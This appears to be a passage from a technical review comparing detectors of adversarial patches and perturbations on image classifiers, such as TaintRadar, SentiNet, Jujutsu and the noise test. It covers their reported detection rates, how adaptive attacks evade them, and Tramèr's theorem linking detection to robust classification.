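| TaintRadar | Li and colleagues | VGG-Face | Glasses | 73.42% | 5.50% |
| SentiNet | Li and colleagues | VGG-Face | Glasses | 0.72% | 2% |

Chen and colleagues also tested Jujutsu on VGG16, where it detected 99.05% of attacks with 1.91% false positives. It therefore looks better than TaintRadar at detecting patches meant to work in any scene, although nobody has compared the two on the same patches. On a set of celebrity faces, however, Jujutsu's first stage detected only 69% of attacks that used patches covering 5% of the image. Attempts to extend Jujutsu to untargeted attacks had little success.

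Neither Jujutsu nor SentiNet measures suppression, so their success is not evidence that suppression overlaps in attacked images. The argument for using TaintRadar is stronger for attacks designed for one person or one photograph, because pasting the suspicious region onto other images may not reveal them.

### Patch detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors have mostly looked for other signs. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses the strong, tightly clustered responses that patches cause in a network's first convolutional layer. It marks the positions whose response exceeds a threshold, groups them into clusters, and repeats this for many thresholds. A small network then uses the number and shape of the clusters to classify the image as patched or unpatched. On image classifiers, SpaNN's detection accuracy was at least 96.64% however many patches the attacker used.

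Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue that a single fixed threshold makes a detector brittle, because an attacker can adjust the patch to look normal at that threshold. TaintRadar has this weakness in principle, since it applies a threshold of 0.15 to every suppression map.

The largest recent comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 defences on 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. It covers object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, instead of classifiers, and does not include TaintRadar, SentiNet or Jujutsu. Most of the patches hide a person from the detector, so the attacker has no target label to promote and the pattern of suppression may be quite different.

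They scored each defence by average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the object detector finds people. The patches reduced the score to 30.7 on average. The best defence, NutNet, which masks the parts of an image that a network trained on clean images cannot reconstruct, raised it to 76.5. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, let the fewest attacks succeed. An overlap score like the one Li and colleagues report is therefore a poor measure of whether a defence works.

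Defences that had learned from a limited set of patches could fail on unfamiliar ones. Average precision with one defence was only 4.2 against a rectangular patch absent from its training data. Retraining the defence on a wider variety of patches, still without that one, raised it to 71.3. TaintRadar needs no attacked images for training, which may help it with new patches, but nobody has tested this on such a broad collection. Zheng and colleagues also found that attackers who know the defence can get past many current methods.

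The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* includes patches that make a detector report a person who isn't there, which is closer to a targeted attack. NutNet and a defence called PAD eliminated these false detections on all six detectors tested. Both defences slightly lowered average precision on clean images, from 92.7 to 89.4 with NutNet and to 91.4 with PAD.

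*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) looks for patches without using the classifier. It divides the image into small blocks, looks for those with unusual pixel statistics and simplifies them before classification. On a vision transformer, this raised accuracy under a patch attack from 0% to 77.9%, compared with 83.9% on clean images. These figures measure how often the classifier gives the right label, so they can't be compared with TaintRadar's detection rates.

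None of these studies retests TaintRadar. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an advance on SentiNet but reports no new measurements. No other group seems to have published a test of TaintRadar in the five years since its release.

Such a test could matter, because results for other detectors have differed between papers. SentiNet's detection rate was 98.5% in its designers' experiment and 73.04% in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used smaller patches. Chen and colleagues report that Jujutsu restores the right label for 77.47% of attacked ImageNet images on ResNet-50, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues list 60% for the same network and dataset. Different patches may account for much of both gaps, but a defender cannot control which patches an attacker uses.

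TaintRadar also seems untested on vision transformers. It needs features that keep their positions in the image, which transformers have, often on a grid as fine as VGG16's. But every transformer layer mixes information from all positions, so by the last layer, the features at one position may reflect a patch elsewhere in the image. The suppression maps might then no longer locate the patch.

### How many alarms would be real

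If one image in 1,000 contains a patch and TaintRadar detects 93% of attacks with a false positive rate of 6%, then among a million images it would flag 930 of the 1,000 attacked ones and 59,940 of the 999,000 benign ones. About 1.5% of its alarms would be real. At Jujutsu's rates on ResNet-50, about 5.3% of alarms would be real.

TaintRadar's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, with no loss of detection, for half of its alarms to be real. The 400 benign photographs in the ImageNet test are far too few to check such a low rate, because at that rate they would probably produce no false alarms at all. Even 10,000 photographs would produce only about nine false alarms.

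A defender could use TaintRadar as a quick first check and run Jujutsu only on the images it flags. If the two detectors made independent errors, together they would catch about 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and 46% of alarms would be real. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because both detectors start from the region that most influences the prediction. A small bird against an empty sky could cause a false alarm in both. Jujutsu would also miss most of the glasses-based attacks that TaintRadar had caught.

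## The view that an attack need not leave any such pattern

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. Hosseini and colleagues argue that an attacker who accounts for the detector can fool the classifier without leaving a telltale pattern in the logits.

### A property the classifier does not need

Developers train a classifier to give the right class the highest logit. They don't usually require the highest logit to stay below a ceiling, or the logits of benign and attacked images to change differently when noise is added. Benign images may still have such properties, but Hosseini and colleagues call them "subtle" because a classifier could work well without them. An attacker can look for a perturbation that changes the label and also gives the image those properties.

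A successful attack has to make the target's logit the highest. That doesn't reveal the attack, because the same is true of every benign image the classifier puts in that class. On this view, any further pattern is a by-product of how common attacks search for a perturbation. PGD, for example, keeps raising the target's lead after the label has changed.

The argument does not show that an attacker can fool both the classifier and the detector while changing each pixel only slightly. Fooling both might take a larger change than the limit allows, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

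### The noise test against informed attackers

Roth and colleagues claimed that even an attacker who knows about their noise test can't evade it. Hosseini and colleagues tested this claim on a ResNet-56 with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their attacks were targeted, stayed within 8/255 and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. They also built their own detector, a small neural network that takes an image's ten logits and the average logits of its noisy copies as input. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each detector flagged.

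| Detector | Attack | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | Standard | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| Noise test | Also works under noise | 3.6 | 48.8 |
| Noise test | Logits resemble benign ones | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Learned detector | Standard | 99.9 | 100 |
| Learned detector | Also works under noise | 74.9 | 93.5 |
| Learned detector | Logits resemble benign ones | 0.0 | 1.6 |
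| Retrained on benign-like attacks | Logits resemble benign ones | 26.6 | 62.7 |
| Retrained on benign-like attacks | Aimed at this detector | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Trained repeatedly | Logits resemble benign ones | 49.4 | 83.1 |
| Trained repeatedly | Aimed at this detector | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Roth and colleagues considered attacks that also work under noise. These were much harder for the noise test to catch at the noise level in the table, but with stronger noise it flagged 58% to 78% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The learned detector also caught most of them, so their logits were still unusual in other ways.

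Attacks whose logits resembled those of benign inputs got past both detectors. Retraining the learned detector on such attacks raised its detection rate to 62.7% at 5% false positives, but an attack aimed at the retrained detector reduced the rate to 1.7%. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated between attacking a detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The final version detected 83.1% of the earlier benign-like attacks but only 2.9% of new ones, which is below its false positive rate.

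The benign-like attacks also lacked the "adversarial cone" that Roth and colleagues had described, and were nearly as stable under noise as benign images.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, independently reached much the same result. They used Roth and colleagues' code on a wide ResNet, again on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. They report the original claim as a 71.4% detection rate, presumably for attackers who knew about the test, since the rate for ordinary PGD was 99.1%. When attacks produced logits like those of benign images, the test detected 17% using one kind of noise and 10% using ten kinds, because using ten requires less sensitive thresholds. A stronger version of the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the test detected none of the images.

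The noise test was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues overcame, although nearly all the designers had tested their defences against informed attackers. Another of the defences flagged images whose class probabilities were unusual for the predicted class, much as a detector based on a single logit vector would. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 10% of attacks that targeted the classifier alone, and a later attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

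### Why ordinary attacks look unusual

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the noise test's original success to how standard attacks are optimised. The predicted class can lose much of its lead under noise either because the lead was unusually large or because noise easily moves the image across the decision boundary.

PGD tends to give the target class a very large lead in logits, while a Carlini-Wagner attack that minimizes the perturbation ends close to the decision boundary, where even weak noise can change the label. The table gives invented leads of "toaster" over "cat" for four images that the classifier labels as toasters.

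| Image | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real toaster | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat after PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Cat after the smallest successful change | 0.1 | −2 | 2.1 |
| Cat after an attack with benign-like logits | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

A test that flags losses above 2 would catch the second and third images, for opposite reasons, and miss the fourth. An attack that works under noise can still have a much larger lead than a photo of a real toaster, which may be why the learned detector caught so many of these attacks.

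The standard attack in Hosseini and colleagues' experiment aimed for a lead of 50, far more than it needed to change the label. This excess may partly explain the 96.6% detection rate.

Roth and colleagues conjectured only that *common* attacks find perturbations that are not robust to noise, and the re-evaluations support this. They also claimed that informed attackers can't avoid the pattern, and this is the claim in dispute. It is wrong for small digital perturbations on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, where an attack can succeed without leaving the pattern.

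### How many logits an attacker can set at once

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and imitating benign logits might be harder with 1,000. Research on ordered top-K attacks is relevant here. The attacker chooses K classes and the order in which the classifier should rank them. For example, the attacker might want the classifier to rank "sea cucumber" first, "barrow" second and "odometer" third for a photograph of a lizard.

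In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) made classifiers rank 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes highest, in a specified order. They attacked 1,000 images that all their networks had classified correctly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) did the same with a new method and much smaller perturbations. The table shows how often each method got all 20 classes in the right order, and the largest change to any colour value, averaged over successful attacks.

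| Network | Success, 2023 | Largest change, 2023 | Success, 2025 | Largest change, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25% | 24/255 | 83% | 7/255 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92% | 23/255 | 98% | 12/255 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 60% | 21/255 | 99% | 9/255 |
| DEiT (transformer; small in 2023, base in 2025) | 75% | 18/255 | 99.6% | 7/255 |

The newer method accounts for only part of the improvement on ResNet-50. When the 2025 team reran the 2023 method on their own copy of that network, it matched the new method's 83% success rate but needed a larger perturbation, with an average largest change of about 28/255. The new method could also set the top 30 classes, with success rates from 41% on DenseNet-121 to 95% on ViT-B.

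Setting more logits requires a larger perturbation. On ResNet-50, the 2025 method's largest pixel change averaged 1.6/255 for a single target and 7.2/255 for 20. Many attackers could make changes this large, since 8/255 is a common limit in detection research.

These attacks control the order of the top 20 logits, which isn't enough to make the logits resemble those of a benign image. The other 980 classes can fall in any order below the chosen ones, and the chosen logits can be almost tied. Paniagua and colleagues often saw such small gaps when the chosen classes were very different from the classifier's original predictions. A detector could flag 20 nearly equal logits. The 2023 paper suggests that a plausible ranking could help an attack avoid detection, but its experiments measure only whether the attack produces the ranking.

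### Whether any logit detector could work

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot use the statistics of logits to detect adversarial examples. This conclusion is much broader than their evidence. They tested one standard network on one dataset of small images, with one limit on the size of the perturbation. Their learned detector had only two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and a different detector might have done better.

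A detector that reads only the logit vector must give the same result for two images with the same logits. If an attacker can give the cat photograph exactly the logits of some real toaster photograph, no such detector can flag the cat without also flagging the toaster, however its designers train it. The same applies to the noise test if the two images also produce the same logits under noise. But the attacker must be able to get that close to a benign image's logits within the size limit, which this argument does not establish.

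On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, an attacker can make the logits resemble benign ones closely enough to defeat the detectors in these experiments. The earlier benign-like attacks still differed from benign logits, and the repeatedly trained detector caught 83.1% of them. Later attacks removed the differences it had learned to use.

The conclusion may not hold for adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier research in which it was hard to make such a network give an image logits that match those of an image from another class. They leave open how well the noise test would work on these networks and whether a better attack exists. If the test did work, it would be partly because the network already resists many attempts to change its label.

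### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

More generally, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector can use it to build a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large.

Suppose a detector works perfectly on a cat photograph up to 8/255. This means that it accepts the original and labels it "cat", and that it either flags or correctly labels every version within 8/255. Now an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. A classifier built from the detector works as follows:

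1. It runs the detector on the attacked image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector flags the image, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search must succeed, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the attacked one. Any other image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The classifier therefore always answers "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

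The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two steps of 4/255 never add up to more than 8/255. It also requires the detector to work against every permitted perturbation, not just those that a particular attack finds. The classifier needs no extra training data, but it would be far too slow to use, because searching all nearby images is intractable for a neural network.

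A logit pattern that revealed every attack up to 8/255 would therefore also make it possible to classify images correctly under attacks up to 4/255. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data correctly classified about 79% of images under attacks up to 4/255.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the error rate on clean images from 100%, then compared the result with the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the perturbation size. For 12 of the 14, the published figures implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed. Feature squeezing, for example, implied at least 67% accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean limit of 0.5, where the best classifier reached 54%. Tramèr thinks this is mainly because most designers had tested only fixed attacks.

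The noise test passed this check because its claimed results implied 66% accuracy, below the 79% of existing classifiers. Yet attackers who knew about the test had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The check can identify suspiciously strong claims, but it can miss false claims that are more modest.

The theorem does not rule out detection. Robust classification is presumably possible, since people can do it, and the theorem's reverse direction turns a robust classifier into a slow detector that works at twice the classifier's perturbation size. Tramèr also concedes that unlimited computing might make robust classification easier, which would make a good detector less surprising. He thinks this is unlikely because a lack of data, rather than computing, seems to limit robust classifiers.

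Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a detector for CIFAR-10 with a mathematical guarantee. For 37% of images, it provably labels the clean image correctly and never accepts a wrong label after any change of up to 8/255. The best comparable guarantee for a classifier covered 39% of images, for changes of up to 4/255. These figures are close, as the theorem would suggest, and far below the detection rates that designers report for fixed attacks.

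### Informed tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations mostly agree with the older ones. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers instead of in its logits. The paper also tests the detector on CIFAR-10 by attacking it and the classifier together at 8/255. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector on its own gave a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23%.

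Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that their informed attacks nearly always evaded detection by energy and softmax confidence. They also tested two detectors that use a network's internal features. At a false positive rate of 5%, each caught at most 1.5% of the attacks aimed at it on each of three image datasets.

Their own detector did much better. It uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then learns to give attacked images their true labels. The detector flags an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the class that the classifier predicted. The table shows the percentage of attacks the detector caught, at a false positive rate of about 5%, when the attacker also targeted the verifier.

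| Images | PGD, 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7 | 2.4 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 46.9 | 62.0 |

The verifier is essentially an adversarially trained classifier. It is less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the original classifier, at 85.7% versus 93.4%. When the researchers left out the training on attacked images, the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The detector's success fits Tramèr's theorem, since its robustness comes from a network trained to resist attacks, not from a pattern that attacks leave.

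That robustness did not extend to the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two collections of small images. The Euclidean limit of 3 is large for such images, six times RobustBench's limit for CIFAR-10. If the change is spread evenly, every colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel image can shift by about 14/255. An STL-10 photograph has nine times as many pixels, so the same limit allows only about 5/255, which may partly explain the higher detection rate on those photographs.

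Some signs outside the logits may be harder to remove. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) presents a detector that measures how close to linear the network is around an image. Attacks that defeat the noise test weakened this detector only slightly, but they were designed to evade only the noise test.

### Patches, physical scenes and limited access

None of this settles whether a patch must leave a pattern, since Hosseini and colleagues tested only global perturbations. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply either, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one copy of a photograph has a small patch in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right. Each copy differs from the original by one small patch, but a single patch covering all the differences between the two copies would stretch across most of the image.

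The logits alone probably can't expose a patch if the attacker can make them resemble those of a benign image. TaintRadar also uses where in the image the suppression comes from, which can differ between two images with the same logits. Informed attacks by its designers had limited success, but it lacks an independent evaluation like the one that defeated the noise test.

Keeping the logits close to benign ones is probably harder in a physical attack. An attacker who edits a digital file can check the exact logits it will produce, but a printed patch has to work from different distances and in different light. The experiments on benign-like logits did not include a camera, so how much harder it is remains unknown.

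The attacker's access to the classifier also matters. The informed attackers in the CIFAR-10 experiments knew every weight of the classifier, and without that knowledge, the order of 20 classes is similarly hard to control. Paniagua and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 attacks do not easily transfer from one network to another.

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network on the defended system's outputs and attack that instead. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) measured how well the noise test protects against such attackers. The test's average improvement over an undefended network was 19.3% on CIFAR-10, but only 2.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. A detector can also deprive the attacker of training data, because the system gives no label for the images it flags. This works only if the detector is accurate and doesn't reject too many benign images.

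Other attackers send a system many slightly altered images and use its scores to choose the next change. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor before the system reports its scores. The predicted label stays the same, but the scores become unreliable for choosing the next change. The method doesn't detect attacks, and it has no effect on attackers who use only the labels. Those attackers typically need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need only dozens.

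A defender can also look for the stream of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes one such detector and reports that an attacker who knew about it could still succeed, but only by adding substantial visible noise.

A detector can therefore be useful even if attackers can evade it, as long as evading it makes the attack harder or less effective. As Byrd Victorica and colleagues made the attacker put more weight on avoiding their patch detector, SpaNN, the patch lost its effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN's detection rate fell. They tested only single patches that hide people, so the result may not apply to patches that promote a target label.

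In Hosseini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, benign-like attacks evaded logit detectors while staying within the same 8/255 perturbation limit as standard attacks and fooling the classifier just as reliably. The attacker had to know about the detector and have full access to the classifier, so such a detector may still catch people who run standard attack software without adapting it.
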